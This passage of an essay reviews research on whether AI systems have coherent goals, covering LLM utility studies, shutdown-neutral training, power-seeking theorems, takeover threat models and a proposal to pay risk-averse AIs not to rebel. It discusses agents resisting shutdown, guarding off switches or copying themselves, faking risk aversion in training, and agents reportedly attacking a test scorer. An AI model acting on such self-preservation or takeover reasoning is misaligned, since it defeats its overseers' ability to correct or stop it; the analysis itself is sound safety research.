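The completeness measure is much weaker. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when forced to choose, and they show that counting such answers as 50–50 makes the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But GPT-4o might instead have a preferential gap, meaning that it has no preference between the two options and a slightly larger sum wouldn't give it one. The jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too big to distinguish indifference from a gap, and the fitted model would treat a gap as noise. Raising the sum in small steps would be more informative, though even then a wide range of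 "always A" answers could reflect either a gap or a poor sense of what cars are worth.

### Changing the order, the wording and the task

Several groups have found that models' apparent values depend on how the question is laid out. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), all six models chose substantially different options when the options were reordered, though paraphrasing the question usually made no difference. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes models trained on different mixtures of opinions. Changing the mixture shifted the models' survey answers in one direction, but when the options were listed in reverse order, the shift usually went the other way. The models had apparently learned to prefer certain option labels as well as certain opinions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper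 and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise survey-based studies of models' cultural values for often omitting systematic checks for this kind of problem.

*Utility Engineering* includes such checks. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave outcomes similar utilities in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long stretches of irrelevant software logs. Averaging over both orders of the options also removes any constant preference for "A" from the estimated utilities. But a model in use usually sees its options in only one order, so any bias from that order will still affect what it does.

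In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared these choices with the ones the models made when asked directly. They used 50 outcomes, asked about every pair in both orders, and collected 122,500 answers per model.

The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed between settings. The average correlation between rankings was 0.96, and saving lives still ranked above receiving money, which still ranked above debt. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Exchange rates between outcomes changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. The median is more informative than the extreme cases, which exceed 100, because ratios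 become unstable when a utility is close to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was also the most sensitive to its setting. When it was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death might occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

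These shifts undermine one of the most quoted findings in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The figure may be accurate for the question Mazeika and colleagues asked, but it's risky to assume GPT-4o would make the same trade in every setting. The new results don't establish that a model's values change with its task, either. A model writing for Reddit may be choosing what it expects a Reddit user to say, and Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a change in the model's values. A single utility function could still fit the results if it depended on the kind of text being written, but it would then predict nothing about untested kinds of text.

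### Whether the choices predict actions

Naming a preferred task has no consequences for a model that never has to do it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the task they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task, such as sorting words or writing metaphors, and a version twice as long. For the same length of output, they were more likely to choose the short version when the work was tedious, and this aversion to tedium grew with capability. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear.

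More capable models had fewer cycles here too. On the questions, the correlation between capability and the chance of a cycle was −0.67. It was still −0.60 after Wang and colleagues left out models with a strong bias towards one answer position, though a rank-based test was no longer statistically significant. On a separate set of professional tasks, leaving out those models cut the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from larger models having a weaker bias towards the letter A. Wang and colleagues reply that a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That is a fair reply if the question is whether someone could exploit the model, but a weaker bias towards one letter is poor evidence that values are emerging.

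Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it prefers. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, which supports the original finding that the answers fit a scale. They then had the models produce competition entries, which were essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

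| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
| --- | --- |
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best against no urging | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funding something harmful against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse, and that the judges could tell. If a model's ranking were its utility function, and it believed the promise, it should have written better when a better outcome depended on winning. Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor. But they wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so they weren't simply ignoring what the prompt said about consequences. Training had plausibly taught them to avoid helping with obvious harms, but not to try harder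 for the outcomes they rank highly.

Models' preferences carry over into some kinds of behaviour. Slama and colleagues (2026), as cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did other tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task earned a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive it. Persisting in a task is closer to what people mean by having a goal than giving a one-letter answer is.

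These experiments could all detect a stable tendency to favour one thing over another, but none tested whether a model keeps working towards the same outcome over weeks, despite setbacks and distractions. Even the 60% figure for acting on utilities in *Utility Engineering* comes from questions such as which painting the model would save from a fire, which it answers simply by naming one.

### Consistent errors and random ones

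An agent with a stable but wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this by giving a model the same task many times and dividing its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much its individual results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes average out.

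On coding tasks, the researchers scored each attempt by which automatic tests it passed. Suppose three models each write a program many times, and each attempt is run through two tests.

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always passes one test, never the other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
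| Passes each test 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain some of this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent. Telling a model to reason for longer did not have this effect, and slightly reduced incoherence in most models.

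Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the effect of size on coherence depended on the difficulty of the question. Larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions bias fell faster than variance as size increased.

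In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to that point on average, but scatter around the average made up a growing share of their remaining error. They seemed to learn which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The experiments support this for tasks near the limit of a model's ability, but variance is doubtful evidence that a model lacks goals. The measure captures variation in results, which can come from unreliable skill as easily as from an unstable goal. A beginner at chess, for example, loses in a different way every game while trying to win each one. The third model in the table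 has the highest incoherence because it almost always succeeds, so its incoherence is not evidence that it has the weakest goal of passing the tests.

The results also depend on the choice of tasks. An exam question has a right answer that the model has learned to give, and rarely offers it a chance to pursue something else. Hägele and colleagues don't think their tasks involved badly specified training objectives. They worry that where the objective is wrong, bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong objective more accurately. An AI with granite spheres as its goal would be an extreme case. The danger from such an AI would also depend on the absolute amount of bias, which is hard to infer from a fall in bias's share of total error.

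Agents can also correct random errors. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. But an AI writing code can run the tests and fix the errors, as a programmer would. The models in the study date from 2025, and the trend may differ in models that check their work more thoroughly over long tasks.

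### Measuring goal-directedness

In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a formula for measuring goal-directedness. It uses an idea like Brangus's, that a system has a goal if treating it as a maximiser predicts its behaviour well. Given a candidate utility function, their method finds the noisy maximiser of that function that best predicts the agent, then measures how much better this maximiser's predictions are than random guessing. Suppose a robot can turn left or right, and its charger is equally likely to be on either side. A robot that always turns towards the charger scores log 2, or about 0.69, and a robot that ignores the charger scores 0. But a robot with a faulty camera may also score 0, even if it is trying to reach the charger.

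*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities in pursuit of a goal it has been given, and measures those abilities separately. Suppose a model can look up prices and add them almost perfectly when asked to do either on its own. Those abilities imply that it should get about 90 out of 100 shopping budgets right. If it gets only 60 right because it guesses prices instead of looking them up, the shortfall is a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that require several abilities at once, and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

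*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both an agent's behaviour and its network's activations. The agent coped well with changes to its surroundings that left the task equally hard, and with tasks where it had to reach one goal in order to reach another. But it did worse as tasks became harder, and things that looked like goals but had nothing to do with the task could distract it. The paper also uses *probes*, simple programs that try to read information from a network's activations, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. A probe can find that a network represents a goal, but as the dispute over the maze-solving mouse showed, a representation of where something is need not be a desire for it.

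These tests measure how well a model pursues an assigned goal, so they can detect a model that gives up easily or loses track of the task. They aren't designed to discover a model's own goals. An agent could score perfectly without having any lasting preferences, or score poorly because it preferred to do something else.

### Training agents to have preferential gaps

Thornley and Petersen have argued that capable agents can keep gaps in their preferences. Thornley and several colleagues have studied whether training can put a gap where a designer wants one, including in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025). They want an agent that doesn't care how long it runs before someone shuts it down, but works well while it runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the condition they use, called *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. The agent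 may prefer one history to another only if they have the same length. For example, it can prefer ten productive minutes to ten wasted ones, but it has no preference between ten minutes and an hour.

The training method gives the agent less reward each time it repeats a length it has already chosen. Suppose an agent plays two rounds and can make each one short or long. It earns 1 point per round for doing its task as well as possible in the time available, but if it picks the same length twice, the second round earns only half a point. Choosing long twice earns 1.5 points, and choosing one of each earns 2. If the agent can't remember the previous round, it can't deliberately alternate, so it does best by choosing each length with equal probability, which earns 1.75 points on average.

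Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in *gridworlds*, which are simple simulated grids of squares. They scored the agents for *Neutrality*, which is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose any available length, and for *Usefulness*, which is roughly how well the agent does its task given the length it chose. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the agents came close to the best possible score on both.

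Reinforcement learning can produce an agent that is competent at its task and shows no preference about how long it goes on. *The Hot Mess of AI* would count some of this agent's behaviour as variance if the target were a particular length, although the agent has learned to choose at random. It learned this because random choice maximises its training reward, a single number summed over many rounds. An observer who sees the whole series of rounds can therefore describe the agent as a maximiser, while one who sees only separate choices finds no preference between lengths.

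A gridworld agent is much less capable than a language model that knows what shutdown is and can work out what its trainers want. The test could detect whether an agent favours longer runs among the options it is given, but not whether a more capable agent would create a new option, such as copying itself elsewhere. High scores at the end of training also don't mean that the gap will last, because later training on long, profitable tasks could remove it.

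## Which weaker kinds of goal-directedness are still dangerous

In the discussion of DragonGod's complaint, a commenter listed six agents that fall short of maximising expected utility. The commenter thought the granite-sphere argument would still apply to all of them:

- an agent with all the biases that humans have;
- an agent that violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but only rarely or in unimportant ways;
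- an agent that tries to maximise spheres for one second in every five, and spends the other four stopping people from switching it off;
- an agent with arbitrary prohibitions, such as never sending its motors a command whose hash starts with 123;
- an agent with five goals, only one of which is consequentialist;
- an agent whose goal changes when cosmic rays hit it, and which humans can't correct.

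### Testing the six agents

Suppose that each of these agents is much better than people at science, planning and persuasion. Human biases would do little to make the first one safe. People have those biases and have still conquered continents and driven other species extinct. A general who keeps sending soldiers into a losing battle because many have already died there can still win the war. A bias would help only if it specifically discouraged takeover. For example, an agent with a very strong preference for the status quo might never start a war, though it might fight hard to keep what it already had.

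The second agent might share the fruit shopper's cyclic preferences about apples, pears and quinces but be perfectly consistent about granite. It would lose a few pence to any trader it met, but it would still take everyone's land. But a single violation can matter a great deal, depending on which preferences it affects. Thornley's gridworld agents violate completeness by having no preference between a short run and a long one, and their designers hope this will make such agents safe to switch off.

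An agent that works on its goal for only one second in every five would take five years to dig a quarry that a full-time maximiser could dig in one. People couldn't use the delay to switch it off if it spent the rest of its time guarding the switch. If it did nothing during that time, they might be able to switch it off, unless it had already used some of its working seconds to lock them out. It would be much safer if it also forgot its plans at the end of each second.

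The agent that avoids commands whose hash starts with 123 is hardly restricted. A hash is a number that a standard formula computes from a piece of text, and changing one character usually gives a completely different number. About one hash in 4,096 starts with 123 when written in hexadecimal (base 16). If a command has such a hash, the agent can add a harmless pause to it and send the new version instead. A prohibition on seizing other people's resources would be much more useful, because slightly rewording a plan would not get round it. But it would have to cover indirect methods too. An agent that may not seize a power station might build a second machine without the prohibition, or persuade a human to seize the station for it.

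Suppose the agent with five goals wants as many spheres as possible, and also wants to tell the truth, keep its promises, speak politely and keep tidy records. The last four goals affect how it takes people's land but don't require it to leave the land alone. They could still help, because the agent would have a reason to keep any promise not to take the land, and would answer honestly if people asked about its plans. How much protection this gives depends on how the agent combines its goals. Promise-keeping would protect people if it could veto a plan, as a member of Wentworth's committee can, but in a weighted sum, enough spheres could outweigh it.

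The sixth agent may want spheres today and cubes tomorrow, so no fixed ranking of spheres and cubes describes it. But any land, energy or control of the off switch that it seizes to make spheres will still be useful for making cubes. Frequent changes of goal would therefore disrupt its production more than they reduced its power. Letting people correct it would improve safety much more than these changes do, because people could replace a harmful goal or turn the agent off.

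All six agents look for effective ways to get what they want, and none has a strong enough reason to leave other people's resources alone. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that a harmful act can have a modest aim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents behind it seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer in their test worked. Agents can have that aim without a utility function covering every situation they might face, and the attack isn't evidence that these agents had one.

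### One outcome after shutdown, three without it

Instrumental convergence has some mathematical support, which starts from a simple count.

Suppose an AI can either shut down or keep running and make spheres, cubes or pyramids. If we assign these four outcomes utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at random, all 24 assignments are equally likely. An AI that picks the best outcome shuts down only if shutdown has a utility of 4, which is true in six of the 24 assignments. It keeps running in the other 18, or three-quarters.

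The AI doesn't need to be a maximiser for this to work.

| How the AI chooses | Cases out of 24 in which it keeps running |
| --- | --- |
| Picks the best outcome | 18 |
| Picks the second best | 18 |
| Picks the worst | 18 |
| Picks at random | 18 on average |
| Considers shutdown first, and takes the first outcome with a utility of at least 2 | 6 |
| Always shuts down | 0 |

The first four rules treat outcomes alike, so if two outcomes swap utilities, the AI's chances of choosing them swap too. Each outcome is equally likely to have any of the four utilities, so the AI is equally likely to choose any of the four outcomes. The AI stays on in three of them, so it has a three-in-four chance of staying on. That figure doesn't apply to the last two rules, because they favour shutdown over the other outcomes.

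The three-quarters figure depends on how many things the AI can make, so it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast. If the AI could make 300 different things instead of three, the proportion would rise above 99%, even though the AI would choose in the same way.

### Optimal agents and retargetable ones

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed this kind of argument for agents that act over many steps. Their agents move between a finite number of states, each of which gives a reward, and follow an *optimal policy*, one that earns the most reward possible over time. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there on average, across many different reward functions. The formula is

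power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward in state *s*, V(s) is the highest total reward an agent can expect starting from there, and γ, the discount factor, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in the starting state, which the agent can't change, and the fraction turns the total into an amount per step. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay for good has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

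Turner and his co-authors proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. "Most" here means that if you shuffle which states get which rewards in any reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the state with more options as favour the one with fewer. A shut-down agent can't move to any other state, so agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

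Power in this sense can be harmless. A robot that avoids breaking a vase keeps its options open, because it can break the vase later but can't unbreak it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know when agents that seek power will take it away from others.

Trained agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimality with a weaker condition called *retargetability*. Suppose an agent's choices depend on adjustable settings, such as the utilities in the shutdown example. The agent is retargetable from shutdown to the other outcomes if, whenever its settings make it favour shutdown, rearranging them would make it favour staying on. If there are always *n* ways to do this, and they never lead to the same settings twice, then at least *n* times as many settings make it favour staying on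 as make it favour shutdown. In the shutdown example, if the AI picks the best outcome, we can swap the utility of shutdown with that of spheres, cubes or pyramids, so *n* is 3, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6.

Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better learning algorithms are more retargetable, because people want algorithms they can direct to many different tasks. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. An early algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so increasing the reward for treasure in other rooms made no difference to where it went. A later one, Go-Explore, explores far enough that changing the rewards could change which treasure it pursues. A developer who wants an AI that can do almost any job wants something close to a retargetable algorithm.

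Retargetability leads to self-preservation only if the settings are about later outcomes. Suppose the player in the same game has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down the ladder straight away. If its rewards are for the moves themselves, and it is equally likely to choose any of them, then four times in five it will make a different move and die. A robot whose utility depends on its own twitches could be retargetable and still do nothing to protect itself. Turner and Tadepalli list this as one of the cases where their results needn't cause concern, along with an AI whose goals match people's interests and one that isn't retargetable.

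### What training leaves open

Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, so a count of all possible goals may not apply to the goals that training produces. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals that would explain how the agent behaved in training. Many different goals usually fit. For example, a game-playing agent that was supposed to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead, and both goals fit its behaviour in training. An agent's behaviour in training also doesn't directly show how it values places it has never been.

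Suppose developers train a robot in one warehouse and then move it to another, where it can either shut down or explore. The new warehouse has nine places that the robot could keep returning to. Shuffling the values it assigns to those places and to shutdown doesn't change how it should have behaved in the old warehouse, so all the shuffled goals are compatible with its training. Krakovna and Kramar prove that, under their assumptions, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of these goals lead the robot to avoid shutdown, where *n* is the number of places it could keep returning to. With nine places, that is at least 90%.

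The proof also depends on how much the robot cares about the future. Krakovna and Kramar assume that it collects the reward for shutdown only once, but can collect the reward for a place every time it is there. If shutdown is worth 5, staying in a charging bay is worth 2 per step, and each step's reward counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, the bay is worth

2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 20

and the robot stays on, although it values shutdown more than any single step in the bay.

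Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the robot has learned a goal, that training picked this goal at random from all those compatible with the training, that the robot cares enough about later rewards, and that it cannot get back to anywhere it visited in training. The random choice is the hardest assumption to accept, because neural networks carry over what they have learned to new situations, if imperfectly. The maze-solving mouse, for example, often reached the cheese even when researchers had moved it away from the corner. An AI that has accepted shutdown in thousands of varied situations will probably be more likely to accept it in the next one than an AI whose goal was picked at random. But nobody knows how much more likely, and a new situation in which the AI could prevent its own shutdown may be quite unlike anything in its training.

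### When power helps to predict a choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports two philosophers' doubts. David Thorstad argues that the theorems about reinforcement learning don't strongly support worries about catastrophe. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts that some things are useful for most goals but denies that seeking power is one of them. Gallow also complains that people can make the claim about power trivially true by defining "power" as the ability to get what you want without giving anything up.

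Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim about power, and tries to find out how much. He gives an expected-utility maximiser a random utility function and lets it choose between two situations. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries. The agent is more likely to choose a situation that offers every lottery available in the other, plus others. Survival roughly meets this condition, because a living agent can always do nothing and get much the same result as a dead one. Free information also meets it, because an agent can always ignore the information.

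Few real choices are so simple, since most actions rule out some possibilities and open up others. Tarsney proves that in such cases no measure of power can always predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

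| Agent | Expected utility if it eliminates one | Expected utility if it boosts one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't tell which situation an agent will prefer if we know only that it has some goal.

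This uncertainty shrinks if an AI could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents would find that at least as good as any other option. Something close to absolute power would be nearly as attractive, unless getting it required very large sacrifices or the agent was already doing very well. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most informative about AI systems with a good chance of taking over completely. It may reveal little about systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power means giving up other things, such as a quiet life.

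That result makes it harder to learn about the danger from early, limited systems, because they may show little interest in power while it is out of reach. However, Tarsney's agents have random goals, whereas real developers could try to train an AI to dislike seeking power. He suggests that a dislike of power is no more likely than a liking for it when we know nothing about an agent, but we should know something about an AI after training it.

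An agent can also have power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza, all so meek that they would go along with anyone's suggestion. Each could get any topping, so in his sense each has absolute power over the pizza. People would be in a similar position with an AI that always deferred to them. But if an AI wants different things and won't defer, any power it gains over a particular outcome is power that people lose.

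### Grace's pseudo-agents

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether AI will be goal-directed in the way the case for existential risk assumes. She points out that the kind of goal-directedness there are commercial reasons to build may not be the kind that would drive a system to control everything. A utility maximiser would seek anything that helps it achieve its goal, which could be all the resources in the universe. Two such agents can clash even if their goals look compatible. Red cubes would satisfy both an agent whose goal is to make everything red and one whose goal is to make everything a cube, but the two might still fight over the energy needed to make them.

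Grace uses *pseudo-agent* for any system that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximiser. Strictly speaking, every real agent is a pseudo-agent, since none can maximise exactly, but some come much closer than others. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by turning the heating on and off. A cleverer one might also open the windows. A system much closer to a maximiser might buy research, influence its owner's culture and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace places humans somewhere on this range and thinks they are already enough like maximisers to be alarming.

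She calls systems that are much less like maximisers than humans are *weak pseudo-agents*. One example is a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It might do the job reliably, but it would never think of a strange new way to tidy the house. It also wouldn't try to make itself more coherent, because none of its rules would lead it to think about that. A more sophisticated system might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It would plan and forecast, but it wouldn't invent a technology for controlling customers' brains, because people who run shops don't do that.

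None of the six agents on the commenter's list is a weak pseudo-agent. The agent with human biases makes mistakes, and the agent with changing goals has no lasting purpose, but both look for new ways to get what they want, which the tidying robot doesn't do. This suggests that the danger depends more on the search for new methods than on consistency.

Grace thinks customers may prefer weaker agents. If a maximiser is likely to cause disaster whenever its goal is slightly wrong, it is also likely to cause smaller problems for its owner, because the owner can't specify a goal perfectly. Employers often prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who advances the company's interests in unexpected ways. She still expects the market to produce more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm will fall on people other than the buyer.

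Grace's argument works best for jobs that people already know how to do. Someone who wants a cure for a disease or a faster chip needs methods that nobody has thought of yet. One of her scenarios for a safer future was an economy where most demand is for systems like GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which transform an input and don't try to change the world. That looks less likely now that developers train language models to carry out long tasks. But she is right that the pressure towards goal-directedness would have to be strong enough to produce the dangerous kind, and nobody has measured how much goal-directedness a disaster would take.

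### Maximisers with limited ambitions

Even a perfect maximiser wouldn't necessarily try to control everything. Grace notes exceptions for agents that care only about the near future and agents whose goals are easy to satisfy.

A short horizon makes slow plans unattractive. Suppose a maximiser can make 10 spheres a day by working peacefully, or spend 30 days seizing every quarry and then make 1,000 a day for ever. If each day's spheres count for 0.9 as much as the previous day's (a discount factor of 0.9), the peaceful plan is worth 100 and the seizure about 424. With a discount factor of 0.8, the peaceful plan is worth 50 and the seizure only about 6. The agent prefers the seizure when the discount factor is above about 0.86. Turner and colleagues describe the extreme case, an agent that cares only about its next reward and so has no general reason to keep its later options open.

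But this protection depends on how long a takeover would take. If the same agent, with a discount factor of 0.8, could seize the quarries in three days instead of 30, the seizure would be worth 2,560. A time horizon that keeps a weak AI peaceful may therefore not restrain a stronger one that can take over faster.

An agent with a satiable goal wants a certain amount of something and no more. If it wants 400 granite spheres, for example, it has no use for a mountain of granite once it has them. But it may still want guards, cameras and spare spheres if it wants to be as sure as possible of having 400. The goal is much safer if the agent treats a 99% chance of having 400 as good enough and stops there.

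A narrow goal covers only a small part of the world. An agent that values only the spheres made in one workshop gains nothing directly from quarries in another country. But to protect its production of spheres, it might want to control the power grid that supplies the workshop, or the officials who could close it. A narrow goal therefore reduces the danger most when the agent can achieve nearly everything it wants without outside help, and when outsiders pose little threat to it.

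These limits all work by reducing what the agent could gain from more power. They don't require the agent to care about anyone, but someone has to get them into the agent's values, where a slight error could matter. For example, if designers meant an agent to want 400 spheres in total but it instead wants 400 more every day, it will keep needing more granite and could still gain from more power.

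### Paying an AI not to rebel

Risk aversion also restrains a maximiser, by making a gamble on takeover less attractive than a safe alternative. In section 1's example, an AI whose utility was the square root of the number of spheres turned down a 50% chance of seizing everything. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Thornley therefore propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, then paying them to cooperate.

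MacAskill compared the reasoning with politics when he explained it to the podcaster Robert Wiblin. Rebellions are rare in rich democracies partly because people there have comfortable lives to lose and not much more to gain. An AI that values money linearly is harder to satisfy. If it had a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars, it would want more than $500 trillion not to try, and it might reasonably doubt that anyone would pay.

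A risk-averse AI could accept far less. Forethought's proposed utility function for wealth *w*, in dollars, is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where a higher α means more risk aversion. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never goes above 1, so owning the universe is only slightly better than having a few thousand dollars if α is 0.01. Suppose the AI gets nothing if its rebellion fails or if people break their promise to pay. It will cooperate if its chance of being paid, multiplied by the utility of the payment, is greater than its chance of a successful rebellion.

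| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Smallest offer that works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | about $12 |
| 50% | 90% | about $81 |
| 50% | 51% | about $394 |
| 95% | 90% | none |

The $394 is what all the AI's future pay is worth to it today. If it discounts the future at 10% a year, that comes to around 10 cents a day. An AI with a much lower α of 0.000001 would want about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for the work of a very capable system. That AI would be close to neutral about small risks, so it would be nearly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001.

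More risk aversion isn't always better. If α were high enough, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than work for a 51% chance of $394.

The last row of the table shows the plan's main weakness. If the AI thinks it is more likely to take over than to get paid, no sum of money will dissuade it. Forethought accepts this, and sees the proposal as meant for earlier systems that might fail to take over. These could be paid to admit that their goals aren't what their developers intended, or to help make later systems safe. The AI also has to believe the offer. As MacAskill told Wiblin, an AI can't sue people who break a contract, and it may suspect that the offer is a test.

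A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* suggested that AI systems that take risks might be better, because they would try to take over early, when they were likely to fail, and the attempt would alert everyone to the danger. Cautious systems might wait until they were stronger. Thornley replied that an AI would need some real chance of success before it tried, perhaps more than 1%, and that this is a lot of risk to accept for the sake of evidence. People might also dismiss a failed attempt as a malfunction. The commenter still thought failed attempts would be much more convincing than anything an AI revealed in return for payment, but would on balance prefer risk-averse systems if developers could choose.

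Another critic thought the plan conflicted with giving AI good motives. An AI that wanted to solve the alignment problem, or to help countries agree to slow down, would sometimes have to risk resources. If an AI works only for safe pay, people can get good work from it only where they can judge the work. The same critic worried that an AI with other goals could pretend to be risk-averse during training.

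The most important unknown is whether risk aversion learned from small gambles would carry over to a chance of taking over the world. Thornley described small, then unpublished experiments on models with about 8 billion parameters, in which training on low stakes carried over to high stakes fairly well, though far from perfectly. He argues that risk aversion is an easier target than most, since developers can calculate exactly which gamble the AI should choose, and a rough approximation would be enough. This is a good reason to run larger experiments, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that has learned to behave well while people are watching, because none of the small gambles offers it a real opportunity to take over.

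### Danger without maximisers

DragonGod worries that competition could displace humans even if no AI is a maximiser. Suppose there are 100 equally rich companies, 99 of which grow by 5% a year. The other has handed all its decisions to AI and grows by 10%. After a century, it owns just over half of the companies' combined wealth. Nobody designed it to take over, it needn't be hostile to anyone, and its AI systems may have no goal beyond doing their daily work. Companies that want to keep up will copy it, and each one that does leaves people with a little less control.

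This route to disaster doesn't depend on any of the theorems about power. It is also slower than a sudden takeover, so people would have more time to respond, for example with taxes or laws, as long as they noticed the problem while they could still act.

Some of DragonGod's critics doubt that the most capable AI could be anything but consequentialist. One of them bases this doubt on where a system's abilities come from. In ordinary software, they come from a programmer who has worked out what to do in each situation. A language model trained only to predict text gets them by imitating people, who worked things out by thinking about consequences. The critic expects imitation to produce a system that matches the best human at every task, which would be superhuman in a sense because no person is that good at everything. To go far beyond that, the critic thinks, a system would have to find its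 own new methods by choosing actions for their effects.

Someone objected that a model trained on protein sequences learns to predict proteins without imitating anybody. The critic replied that evolution, which produced the proteins, also selects for results. This reply uses the word "consequentialist" very loosely, because evolution doesn't predict anything. DragonGod objected more broadly that predicting a large and varied body of text well enough takes general intelligence, and that nothing in principle limits that intelligence to the human level.

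Developers now train models both to predict text and to achieve results that earn rewards, so a model that outperforms every human could owe its success to either kind of training. If the critic is right, the systems most capable of taking over will also be the ones that choose actions for their effects. Those systems could still have human biases, arbitrary prohibitions or a goal that changes from day to day.

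## Whether an agent with many goals would care about humans

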